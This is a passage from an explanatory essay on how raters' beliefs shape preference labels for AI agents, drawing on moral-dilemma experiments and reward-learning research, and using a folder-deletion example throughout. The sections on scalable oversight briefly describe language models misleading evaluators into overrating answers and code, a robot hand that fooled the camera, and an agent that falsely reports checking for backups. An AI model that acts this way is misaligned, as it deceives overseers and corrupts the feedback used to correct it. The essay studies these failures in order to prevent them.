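The first sum is the error from misjudging the responses once the context is known, and the second is the error from getting the context wrong. Suppose a model scores both folder scenarios correctly (10 and −90) but behaves as if only 5% of folders had no backup. The first sum is zero and the second is 10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.25 = 25. The model estimates an advantage of +5 for deleting when the true figure is −20, so in this case the error is exactly 25. If the description gives the rate, the model doesn't have to estimate it.

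The model still has to use the description. Pitis and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2024 generally did better with added context but sometimes gave it too little weight. They measured this with a dataset of more than 20,000 paired items. Within each pair, the prompt and the two responses stay the same but a change of context reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context can't beat guessing. For example, one essay about pineapple on pizza is better if the reader wants nutritional facts, and another is better if the reader cares about the food industry. After training on such pairs, a fairly small reward model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo at judging responses in context.

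A developer can run the same kind of test on a stated fact. The reward model scores both responses under two descriptions that differ only in the backup rate, and the developer checks whether the order of the scores changes when it should. The correct order comes from the raters' labels:

| Stated rate | First version: vote for deleting | Higher score | Second version: vote for deleting | Higher score |
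|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | Delete | 100% | Delete |
| 20% | 0% | Ask | 60% | Delete |
| 60% | 0% | Ask | 0% | Ask |

In the first version, the order should change between 2% and 20%, and in the second between 20% and 60%. A model should pass a pair only if it gets both orders right. A model that ignores the rate always gets one of the two right, so it scores 50% accuracy but passes no pairs. A model that guesses at random passes a quarter of them.

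Both descriptions should mention missing backups, or the model could pass by learning to favor asking whenever they are mentioned. The developer should also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as writing "3 in 10" instead of "30%", and check that the order stays the same. Some of the test facts should be new to the model, because it may have memorized the ones it trained on.

Changing one fact at a time shows where a model goes wrong, but passing such a test doesn't prove it can weigh several facts together. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 14 choices between two patients that a group of people had already judged. In nine of these, the patients differed only in age, drinking or number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, but several disagreed on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred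 patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o, like people, preferred the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but its choices no longer matched theirs when age and drinking differed too. These models are now old, but a paired test should still include some descriptions in which two facts favor different responses.

### Longer texts and artificial cases

Each added fact takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, 80 extra words take 20 seconds, so a rater who judges 1,000 items spends more than five and a half extra hours reading. Grouping items so that a rater reads one description and then judges several pairs of responses saves much of this time.

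Longer texts also make the key fact easier to miss. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2021) repeated well-known survey experiments with shorter and longer texts. In one, people read that a conventional attack had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success, then chose between conventional and nuclear weapons. The stated chance affected their choices less when the text was longer. A second experiment, about trade, had a similar result, and in both, people who read the longer text were less likely to remember the key fact. The effects shrank but didn't reverse. In the trade experiment, relevant details weakened the effect more clearly than filler did, so cutting the filler may not be enough. A developer can put the key fact just before the responses and ask some raters to recall it afterward.

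The same experiments suggest that developers don't need to pretend a scenario is real, because telling people it was hypothetical made no detectable difference to the results.

As more facts are added to a description, their combination can become implausible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. A bank's computer that has no backups and an owner who answers every question within a second is similarly implausible. Raters may not believe such a description, and even if they do, their labels will apply to a case that almost never occurs. It is better to drop a fact or look for a real case with the right features.

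### Steering with true facts

A developer can also influence the labels without writing anything false. In this example, all the raters have the values of the first version, and each row adds one true fact to the description:

| Facts in the description | Expected loss of A (delete) | Expected loss of B (ask) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of such folders have no backup | 30 | 10 | Ask |
| The job will also stall until morning if the agent asks | 30 | 40 | Delete |
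| The folder also contains family photos | 90 | 40 | Ask |

Each new fact reverses a unanimous vote, so the developer can get either label by choosing when to stop adding facts. The developer may do this without intending to deceive, since someone who already thinks the agent should ask will more easily think of the photos than of the stalled job.

Background information can have a similar influence. Keswani and colleagues told participants that patients on dialysis live for 5–10 years on average, to stress that these are life-and-death decisions. Four participants then used those figures as a cutoff for when time on the waiting list began to matter.

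The second step of the procedure gives some protection against a one-sided description, because it requires the developer to include any fact that could change a rater's choice in either direction. To apply it properly, the developer needs people who favor each response to suggest facts. The developer should also list the facts they left out and why, so that others can object. During the pilot, they can remove one fact at a time and see how the vote changes. If removing a single sentence reverses the result, they should check that sentence and its source most closely.

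### Users who never state the facts

Real users rarely write standard descriptions. Malaviya and colleagues examined 3,580 queries from datasets for testing AI models, and three AI models all judged that 1,881 of them (53%) needed more context. The user with the full disk will probably type "free up some space". A model that has learned to ask when the text gives a 30% risk and to delete when it gives 2% may not have learned what to do when the text gives no figure.

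Without context, a model has to make assumptions. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers suited users from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds better than other users, although their human and AI evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this. An agent might similarly assume that every user has automatic backups.

If the agent can look up the missing fact, it should do so before it decides. The labels for scenarios that state the fact as certain then apply directly. If the agent can't look it up, the developer can put a typical backup rate into its instructions, worded as in the description.

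The developer can also train a default into the reward model for when nobody mentions backups. Raters read that 30% of such folders have no backup, but the model sees only the bare request. This is a deliberate exception to the rule about giving raters and the model the same text, and it is safe only if these items all use the same rate, since the model can't see the rate change. The default will also be wrong for groups of users whose real rate is very different, so the developer should still include plenty of items that show the model the rate.

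## Whether raters accept the stated facts

A standard description gives every rater the same facts, but raters may not believe them. A rater who has never lost a file may read that 30% of such folders have no backup and still assume that this one has a backup. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments on moral dilemmas, in which psychologists tell participants what each action will lead to and expect them to accept it.

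### Dilemmas with certain outcomes

Most of these dilemmas are variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by killing one. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, used two of their own. In the car dilemma, you are driving a truck toward a car stopped near a cliff with five people inside, and you can swerve into a bystander instead. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent person off a cliff. Participants said which action was morally better and estimated how likely each outcome was.

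In the first study, with 112 participants, 82% preferred the sacrifice in the car dilemma and 47% in the hostage dilemma. Those who thought the five were more likely to survive it were also more likely to prefer it. But the text said only who would die, so participants had to guess whether the others would live. The second study, with 401 participants, stated every outcome, for example that the bystander "will die and the five people will not die". On average, participants still put the stated deaths at about 77% and the stated survivals at about 54%. The regression results give these approximate averages for each dilemma:

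| Outcome stated as certain | Car | Hostage |
|---|---|---|
| The one dies, if sacrificed | 80% | 86% |
| The five survive, if the one is sacrificed | 74% | 40% |
| The five die, if nobody is sacrificed | 74% | 68% |
| The one survives, if not sacrificed | 62% | 40% |

Their doubts are understandable, since a gangster who makes such an offer may not keep his word. According to the text, the sacrifice costs one life and refusing costs five. According to these averages, the hostage dilemma ends in about four expected deaths either way, while in the car dilemma the sacrifice leads to about two and refusing to about four. Someone who won't push may therefore seem to be following a rule against killing when they simply don't think it would help. (Shou and Song report that nearly everyone's estimates favored the sacrifice, even among those who rejected it, but their formula counts no loss when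 the five die in spite of it.)

Participants might also have made up their estimates to justify their choices. To check this, the second study had some participants choose first and others estimate first. A third group got an extra option in which nobody died. About nine in ten of them took it, so they had no reason to defend either of the original options. The estimates were similar in all three groups, and their link to moral choices didn't depend detectably on the order of the questions. That makes simple self-justification unlikely, but the link is still a correlation, because Shou and Song didn't randomly assign what people believed. Someone's disgust at pushing may lead them both to reject it and to doubt that it would work.

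*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Across these studies, even when the text explicitly said that an action would have a particular outcome, people substituted their own estimates of its likelihood, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments.

### How wording and detail change the answer

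Part of the problem is the word "will", which people often use for what they expect rather than what is certain. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) first had 84 people judge 18 well-known dilemmas. In 14% of their answers, they put the survival of the five at 100%. The figure was 42% when a switch diverted the trolley and 11% when a man's body had to stop it, so people seem to accept a stated outcome more readily if they can see how it would come about. Beliefs again predicted choices, but this time choices still differed between dilemmas with and without physical force after the researchers controlled for beliefs.

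They then randomly assigned 272 other people to read either that outcomes "will" happen or that they have a "100% chance" of happening. In the seven dilemmas they give figures for, the numerical wording raised support for the sacrifice by 4 to 14 percentage points, averaging 9. Because the assignment was random, the wording caused the change. The numbers probably raised support by making people more certain, but the researchers didn't ask this group for probabilities, and numbers may also make people think in a more calculating way. Even when the wording was "100%", only 43% would push the man in front of the trolley. Some of the rest may have doubted the number, while others may have believed it but still thought pushing him was wrong.

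Some studies give participants probabilities below 100%, which is closer to what a developer would do. Shou and Song's earlier *Moral Reasoning as Probability Reasoning* (2015) lowered the stated chance of an outcome from 100% to 80%, 50% and 20%. About 80% of participants eventually changed their decision, so most people do respond to stated numbers.

People don't always respond to stated probabilities as expected utility theory predicts. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked whether someone should save two people by raising the risk of death for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. This adds one expected death whatever the starting risk. On a scale from −5 to 5, people rated the plan 1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25%, and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%. A rater could therefore fully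 believe a stated backup rate and still give a label that doesn't match the expected-value calculation for the folders.

The effect of the stated facts can also depend on which question raters are asked. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, randomly assigned 334 psychology students to read three dilemmas in full or to see only the questions about them. The full text said, among other things, that the sacrifice was the only way to save five people. Students who read it were more willing to carry out the sacrifice, by about half a point on a six-point scale, but both groups gave the same judgments of whether it was appropriate. Those who read the full text also found it more plausible that the sacrifice would work and that nothing better was possible, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the increase in willingness.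 That estimate is partly correlational because the researchers randomized the text and not its plausibility.

### What carries over to rating AI responses

Many of these participants were online workers doing short paid tasks, much like some of the people who label AI responses. They also read a short text about an invented situation and chose between two actions. So it would be unwise to assume that raters believe a fact just because the description states it.

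The problem may be far smaller for everyday facts, though. It is much easier to believe that 30% of old folders have no backup than that a man's body is certain to stop a trolley. Few raters have strong feelings about disk space, and a developer can point to real records. None of these experiments measured how far people accept a stated rate for an everyday fact, so developers have to measure this for each project.

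The 2024 result suggests that the wording of the labelling question could also affect how much raters use the facts. "Is it acceptable for the agent to delete the folder?" may make raters think of a general rule about permission, while "Which would you want the agent to do here?" may make them think more about the circumstances. Raters could read "Which response is better?" either way. Nobody seems to have tested this with preference labels, but a developer could easily include both questions in a pilot.

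### When values shape beliefs

Beliefs may affect choices, but values can also influence beliefs. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto) describes these studies in more detail. One surveyed over 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. On all four issues, people who thought a policy was wrong regardless of its consequences also expected it to have fewer benefits and higher costs. Few of them saw a trade-off. Similarly, people who thought it wrong to push the man in front of the trolley thought he was less likely to stop it and would suffer more.

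These correlations could arise because people disapprove of policies they expect to fail. To test whether moral views also influence factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto gave people an essay arguing either that capital punishment is morally right in itself or that it is morally wrong in itself, with no mention of costs or benefits. The essays changed both readers' moral views and their factual beliefs. Those who read that capital punishment was wrong came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, and those who read that it was right moved the other way.

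Liu and colleagues explain this as a desire for coherence: people are more comfortable if the act that feels right also has the best results. People may not even consider it a mistake to let morality affect their beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence didn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime.

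Raters' moral views can influence their factual estimates, which complicates the earlier tests because they treat a rater's probability and switching point as separate numbers. A rater who thinks an agent should never delete files without permission may, partly for that reason, put the chance of a missing backup at 0.30. The disagreement then looks factual, but telling the rater the real rate may not change the label. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* quotes Liu and Ditto saying that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve."

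The distinction is still worth keeping. The essay experiment shows that moral arguments can change factual beliefs, not that they cause most factual disagreements. And if showing the fact to a random half of the raters changes their labels, then their belief was affecting those labels, wherever it came from.

A developer should keep moral language out of the scenario description. If the text calls the agent "reckless", raters may start to think backups are rarer. Splitting the label also helps, because raters who judge only how bad the outcomes are can't adjust the facts to fit that judgment. These precautions matter more for scenarios about medicine, policing or politics than for scenarios about folders, because people have stronger moral views on those subjects.

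### How far a rater has to move

Acceptance is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a rater starts with the estimate p₀, reads a stated rate q, and moves a share w of the distance between them. The new estimate is

$$p_1 = p_0 + w(q - p_0)$$

and it reaches the rater's switching point s when

$$w = \frac{s - p_0}{q - p_0}$$

In the first version of the folder example, sixty raters start at 0.05 and have a switching point of 0.10. If the description says 0.30, they change from deleting to asking after moving 0.05/0.25, or a fifth of the way. If it says 0.12, they have to move 0.05/0.07, or about 71% of the way. Both rates make asking the better response for anyone who fully accepts them, but the second leaves much less room for doubt. (If raters move evenly on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probability, the shares are 36% and 78%.)

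A rater can reasonably move only part of the way toward the stated rate. Suppose a rater's estimate of 0.05 comes from 40 folders, two of which had no backup. If the developer's figure of 30% comes from 10 similar folders, three without a backup, the rater can pool the samples and get 5 out of 50, or 0.10. If the stated rate were 12%, it would have to come from 100 folders to bring the same rater to 0.10, since (2 + 12)/140 = 0.10.

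| Stated rate | Share of the distance needed to reach 0.10 | Folders in the record needed to reach 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 71% | 100 |
| 15% | 50% | 40 |
| 20% | 33% | 20 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 60% | 9% | 4 |

Partial acceptance can also make a factual disagreement look like one about values. Suppose the description gives a figure of 12% and all 100 raters move halfway toward it. The sixty go from 5% to 8.5% and still choose deleting. The other forty go from 30% to 21% and still choose asking. The vote stays at 60/40, and a developer who assumes that everyone now believes 12% will conclude that the raters want different things. If the figure had been 30%, the sixty would have moved to 17.5%, and all 100 raters would have chosen asking.

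The same problem occurs in the other direction. If the true rate is 8%, everyone who accepts it should choose deleting, but the forty who start at 30% have to move their estimate 91% of the way to 8% before they do. When the stated rate is close to raters' switching points, an unchanged vote is therefore weak evidence that they disagree about values. A developer who wants to find the cause of a disagreement and doesn't need a label for the real rate can use an invented scenario with a rate far from anyone's switching point.

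### Getting a fact accepted

Stating a fact can change what people say about it. In an experiment reported in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025), about 550 people read either that sleep aids harm others or that they help others. The two groups then gave very different answers about how sleep aids affect others. But the question about harm began "Based on what you read", so participants could answer it correctly without believing the text.

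After raters label, a developer should ask them what rate the description gave, and then what they themselves think the rate is. Some raters will repeat the stated number to be agreeable, so in the second question the developer should tell them that it wants their own opinion and that a different answer won't affect their pay. The developer shouldn't hint that the stated number is right.

Raters seem more likely to accept a stated fact when they're told why it's true. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, gave 320 students a dilemma about taking a patient's oxygen or antibiotics to save five others. Some versions explained why the plan would work and why alternatives, such as moving patients to another hospital, would fail. Students who read these versions rated the plan's chance of success at 4.87 on a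 six-point scale, compared with 3.56 for the others, and were more willing to carry it out. Setting the dilemma in the Covid-19 pandemic made it seem more realistic but didn't change the moral responses. In the folder example, a sentence explaining why there are no backups would probably do more to convince raters than realistic details about the office, as long as the reason doesn't suggest that the files are unimportant.

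A source also gives raters a reason to believe a number. The statement "30% of such folders have no backup" includes no evidence. If it instead reads "In a check of 1,000 folders on similar computers, 300 had no backup", raters can see how much evidence there is and weigh it against their own experience. The developer should also say who did the check, and must not make the check up. If the scenario itself is invented, the record can be invented too, but raters should know that it is part of the scenario.

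Sources are less persuasive when people dislike the conclusion. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, about 100 people rated short research reports. They found reports with morally offensive conclusions less plausible than neutral ones (3.25 against 3.62 on average) and less well conducted (3.36 against 3.76). These differences are modest, so a good source is still worth including.

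*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, warns that once people see an issue in strongly moral terms, they become unwilling to look for information that might correct them. Raters who need the evidence may therefore not read it if it is only linked, so the description itself should include the key evidence.

Since a correction can move a rater's estimate without changing the label, the developer should record the two changes separately.

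### Raters who still reject the fact

Some raters will understand the stated fact but not believe it. The developer should decide how to treat them before seeing any labels, because seeing the labels first could lead the developer to choose the rule that gives the preferred result. A rater should count as rejecting the fact only if their disbelief changes their label. For example, a rater with a switching point of 0.10 who reads 30% but believes 20% hasn't fully accepted the number, but would choose asking at either rate.

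| What the rater's answers show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Remembers the wrong rate | Show the description again and collect a new label |
| Believes a different rate, but on the same side of their switching point | Keep the label |
| Believes a rate on the other side of their switching point | Show the source and ask once more, then keep both labels and mark the rater as not accepting the fact |
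| Believes the stated rate, but the label doesn't fit their switching point | Ask for the reason |

The third rule must apply equally to raters who choose deleting and raters who choose asking. If a developer gives only one side a second chance, labels can move in only one direction. Some raters will change their labels because they feel pressured, so the developer should keep the first label.

Researchers often take the simpler approach of asking participants to suspend their disbelief and excluding those who say they couldn't. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud attribute this proposal to Greene and colleagues. Excluding raters this way can produce the wrong verdict, because those who reject a fact may have different values from the rest.

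This example uses the values of the second version, in which sixty raters hate interruptions and have a switching point of 0.40, while the other forty have one of 0.10. The description says that 30% of such folders have no backup, but half of the sixty don't believe it and stick to 5%, perhaps because people who don't want to be asked prefer to think that backups are common. If the developer keeps everyone, 60% choose deleting. If the developer drops the thirty who reject the fact, only 30 of the remaining 70 (43%) choose deleting, and the majority now favors asking. But the dropped raters would have chosen deleting even if they had believed the 30% figure, so dropping them removes half of the people who hate interruptions without correcting any labels.

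Dropping raters can also give the right answer. In the first version, everyone has a switching point of 0.10. If half of the sixty still believe the rate is 5%, the vote is 30 for deleting and 70 for asking. Dropping those thirty leaves a unanimous vote for asking, which all 100 would choose if they believed the stated rate. The raters' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the developer can tell the cases apart only by asking raters for their switching points.

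In an experiment that shows the fact to only half the raters, excluding those who reject it also makes the two groups no longer comparable, because only the informed group can lose members this way. Using the numbers from the second version, suppose that both groups vote 60% for deleting before any exclusions. After the exclusions, the informed group votes 43% for deleting, so the fact seems to have moved the vote by 17 percentage points, although it hasn't changed any labels. The main comparison should therefore include everyone who was randomly assigned. If the developer has to exclude careless raters, the decision should depend on something measured before the groups saw different texts, such as an unrelated attention check.

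For ordinary labels, the developer can report the vote twice, once for all raters and once for only those who accepted the fact. If both votes favor the same response, the majority verdict is the same under either rule. If they don't, the switching points of the excluded raters show whether their disbelief changed their labels. If it did, the developer should check the description before blaming the raters, since several people who doubt the same sentence may know something about backups that its author doesn't.

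## When the disputed fact is what the AI did or can do

A developer can look up a backup rate before writing a scenario, but it is harder to state facts about the AI agent itself, such as what it did out of the rater's sight or how well it will perform after the part the rater saw.

In a new version of the folder example, everyone knows that the folder has no backup. In response A, the agent starts copying it to another drive and will delete the original when it finishes. In response B, it asks the user first. The rater sees only the start of the copying. Interrupting the user still counts as a loss of 10 and losing the only copy as a loss of 100, so a rater should choose A if they think the chance of a botched copy is below 10%. The switching point hasn't changed, but p now depends on the agent's skill. Raters have to guess that skill, and training may improve it.

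### Three models of a rater's choice

Most research on raters' beliefs about what an AI did or can do uses simulated robots and cars. Raters compare two clips, each a short sequence of situations and actions, and the developer infers rewards from their choices. The inferred rewards depend on what the developer thinks raters are comparing.

The return model adds up the rewards within each clip. Nothing has gone wrong yet when clip A ends, while clip B already includes an interruption, so this model predicts A. The regret model scores each action by its advantage:

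$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly afterward, and V*(s) is the expected future reward if it acts perfectly from s onward. A perfect agent doesn't botch copies, so the regret model also predicts A.

Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, in which raters consider what they expect this particular agent to do next. It replaces the perfect agent with π_belief, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the rater expects the agent to follow after training. The score of a clip σ is then

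$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

where γ, the discount factor, makes later steps count for less. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely the rater is to choose each clip. Without discounting, the gaps for the folder are:

| Model | A's lead over B if the rater believes p = 0.05 | A's lead over B if the rater believes p = 0.30 |
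|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 10 |
| Regret | 10 | 10 |
| Belief-based | 5 | −20 |

Only the belief-based model predicts that the two raters will disagree.

The researchers give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters reward it and the trained car copies the route imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

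Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for raters as one that leads them to give labels that train the best agent possible from those clips. The standard is theoretical, and they don't propose calculating it. By this standard, raters should judge the agent by what it will be able to do after training, and assume it is perfect only if training can produce a perfect agent.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

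Let δ be the gap between a rater's estimate of an action's worth and the ideal estimate. Dandekar and colleagues prove that

$$J_\delta \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J* is the expected total reward of the agent trained on ideal labels and J_δ is that of the agent trained on this rater's labels. If δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. This worst case assumes that the agent spends all its time in the situation that the rater misjudged. If that situation accounts for only 5% of the agent's time, weighted by the discount factor, the limit falls to 1.

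An error that doesn't change the rater's choice does no harm. For example, a rater who thinks 3% of copies are botched, when 8% are, misjudges A by 5 points but still correctly chooses it.

The proof covers one-step clips, raters who never choose at random, and an agent that stores a separate choice for each situation and obeys every label. In a neural network, one mistaken label can also change behavior in other situations, which the bound doesn't cover.

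The researchers therefore ran a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns 200 for reaching a goal at the far end of the same edge, but two squares on the way are cliffs that cost 200. Some of its moves are random. Simulated raters judged clips according to their own belief about how many, and the researchers trained the agent on those labels. The table gives its average return:

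| Raters' belief about random moves | Really 0% | Really 10% | Really 30% | Really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when raters assumed it was perfect. When half the moves were random, raters who assumed 10% produced a worse agent than raters who assumed none, even though their belief was closer to the truth.

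The largest loss came from underrating a perfect agent, whose return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when raters assumed 30% random moves. Overrating a clumsy agent reduced the return less, by at most 1.22 at 30% random moves and 3.55 at 50%. These figures depend on where the cliffs are, so they don't show that underrating is generally worse than overrating.

### The driving study

To test whether real raters take an agent's abilities into account, Dandekar and colleagues asked 259 people to compare 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving in a simulator. In each pair, one clip showed a faster maneuver, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other a more cautious one, such as staying behind it. Before the comparisons, the researchers randomly assigned each person to see a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video.

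After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, then averaged those for each person.

People who had seen the crash video preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe one (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The researchers call this a small effect. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one), though a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

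Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, this is good evidence that what raters see of an agent can change their labels. The confidence filter weakens this evidence somewhat, because the videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about. If so, the filter kept different kinds of answers in each group. The researchers defend the filter by arguing that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. Results with every answer included would still be useful.

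It is less certain that the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. Right after watching, people wrote which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the comments for safety. The ratings were lower in the crash group, which fits the researchers' explanation. But a crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general, which would lead them to write more about safety and choose more cautious clips.

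The researchers picked the two videos to push beliefs in opposite directions, so the study doesn't show that raters normally misjudge agents. We also don't know whether more accurate beliefs would have produced a better driver, because no one trained a car on these labels.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Instead of correcting raters' beliefs, a developer can try to infer them from the labels. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that raters add up the rewards in a clip and then add a guess about the future:

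$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here r is what the rater wants, and V(s_T) is how well they expect things to go from the clip's last state. Training estimates r and V together and keeps only r, so the rater's expectations needn't be accurate.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. Under a regret model that assumes the rater knows the real layout, this choice implies that the rater likes the left edge for its own sake. Their model can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken V.

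A test of this used two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls. Trained separately on each rater's choices, the model recovered the same goal from both. However, even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

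Learning is faster if both clips end in the same situation, because V then cancels out. For example, both clips could end with the folder safely copied and the original deleted, but the agent asks the user first in only one. Raters then compare only an interruption with no interruption, whatever they think of the agent's copying skills. Shared endings should also help when a developer pools many raters, because they avoid the hidden-context problem that arises when a model fits one V to people with different beliefs.

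The cancellation requires that raters' beliefs stay fixed while they watch. If the agent fumbles in one clip, a rater may expect more mistakes from it afterward, even though both clips end in the same situation. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such updates in future work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the related problem of using people's actions to infer what they want while they are still learning how to get it.

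The method also assumes that raters can see the whole situation, that rewards can express the raters' long-term goals, and that raters judge a clip by the future they imagine following it. If raters instead judge by advantage and are wrong about how the environment works, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover their goals, even from an unlimited number of choices.

Raters' mistakes are less serious when they concern only the agent's policy. Marklund and Van Roy show that if raters understand the environment, rewards learned from unlimited choices can still rank every policy correctly. This is consistent with the bound from Dandekar and colleagues, which applies to an agent that takes whichever action the labels favor in each situation. An agent that uses the learned rewards to plan ahead can correct for raters underestimating or overestimating it. The developer shouldn't count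 on this correction with a realistic number of labels.

### When raters misread what the agent did

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera instead, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good feedback. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and code.

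They treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. In the robot example, the praise is good evidence that people want the ball grasped, but no evidence that they want a hand in front of it. The model describes behavior by its features, and an evaluator's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If the developer knows how strong those beliefs are, only the values are unknown.

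One of their examples is about code. The numbers show how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present:

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the developer has scores only for blocks 2 to 5. The evaluator missed the vulnerability in block 5, so none of these scores reflects what they think of vulnerabilities. Any value for a vulnerability fits the data, including a positive one, so the developer could end up rewarding insecure code. Adding block 1, where the evaluator does notice the vulnerability, solves the problem even though they still miss the one in block 5. The evaluator believes the two blocks differ only in that block 1 has a vulnerability, so the difference between their scores is the value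 they place on it.

Evaluators can miss some problems, but they have to catch each kind at least sometimes, in examples varied enough to distinguish it from other features. Suppose an agent deletes folders and falsely reports that it checked for backups. If raters believe the report and approve, their approval shows only that they like deletions made after a check. The developer also needs cases in which raters can see that the agent skipped the check.

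The harder requirement is knowing what the evaluator believed. For one simple feature, a developer can ask the evaluator after labeling, "Did the agent check for a backup?", and compare the answer with the log. For complex behavior, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations to describe both what happened and what the evaluator noticed. To capture the evaluator's view, they propose prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this speculative and haven't tested it. A prompt might change the model's output but not its internal representations, which would then still include vulnerabilities that the evaluator missed.

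A simpler version may work if the evaluator's only problem was that they couldn't see something. The developer shows the reward model only what the evaluator saw during training, then gives it the full record when it scores new behavior. A reward model trained on the full record can learn to reward hidden behavior that the evaluator never approved. This fix assumes that the reward model understands the visible part no better than the evaluator does.

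More labels won't necessarily make up for a wrong estimate of the situation. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyze a system that learns rewards from comparisons but must estimate part of the situation from incomplete observations. Their upper limit on the error in the learned rewards combines sampling error, the effect of wrong estimates of the hidden situation, and a bias from a term that keeps the calculation stable. Quadrupling the number of labels would halve the sampling error but not directly reduce the other two.

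Their theory assumes that the learning system makes the mistaken estimates and that the labels follow the correct ones, so it doesn't cover misinformed raters. It also requires the hidden situation to change enough for old errors to fade. The original folder example doesn't meet that condition, because a missing backup stays missing.

### Showing raters how the agent behaves

Giving raters better information is often simpler. If they disagree about what the agent did, the developer can show them the relevant part of the log or another camera angle. If they disagree about what it can do, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, or showing them examples of its behavior. They suggest repeating the examples as training continues, so that raters' beliefs stay accurate as the agent changes.

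Because a video can shift labels, a developer could use one to get the labels they want. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the examples are representative. Calibration means showing raters an unfiltered sample of what the current agent does, including its failures. Leaving out the failures to make raters trust the agent would be manipulation, even if every clip were real.

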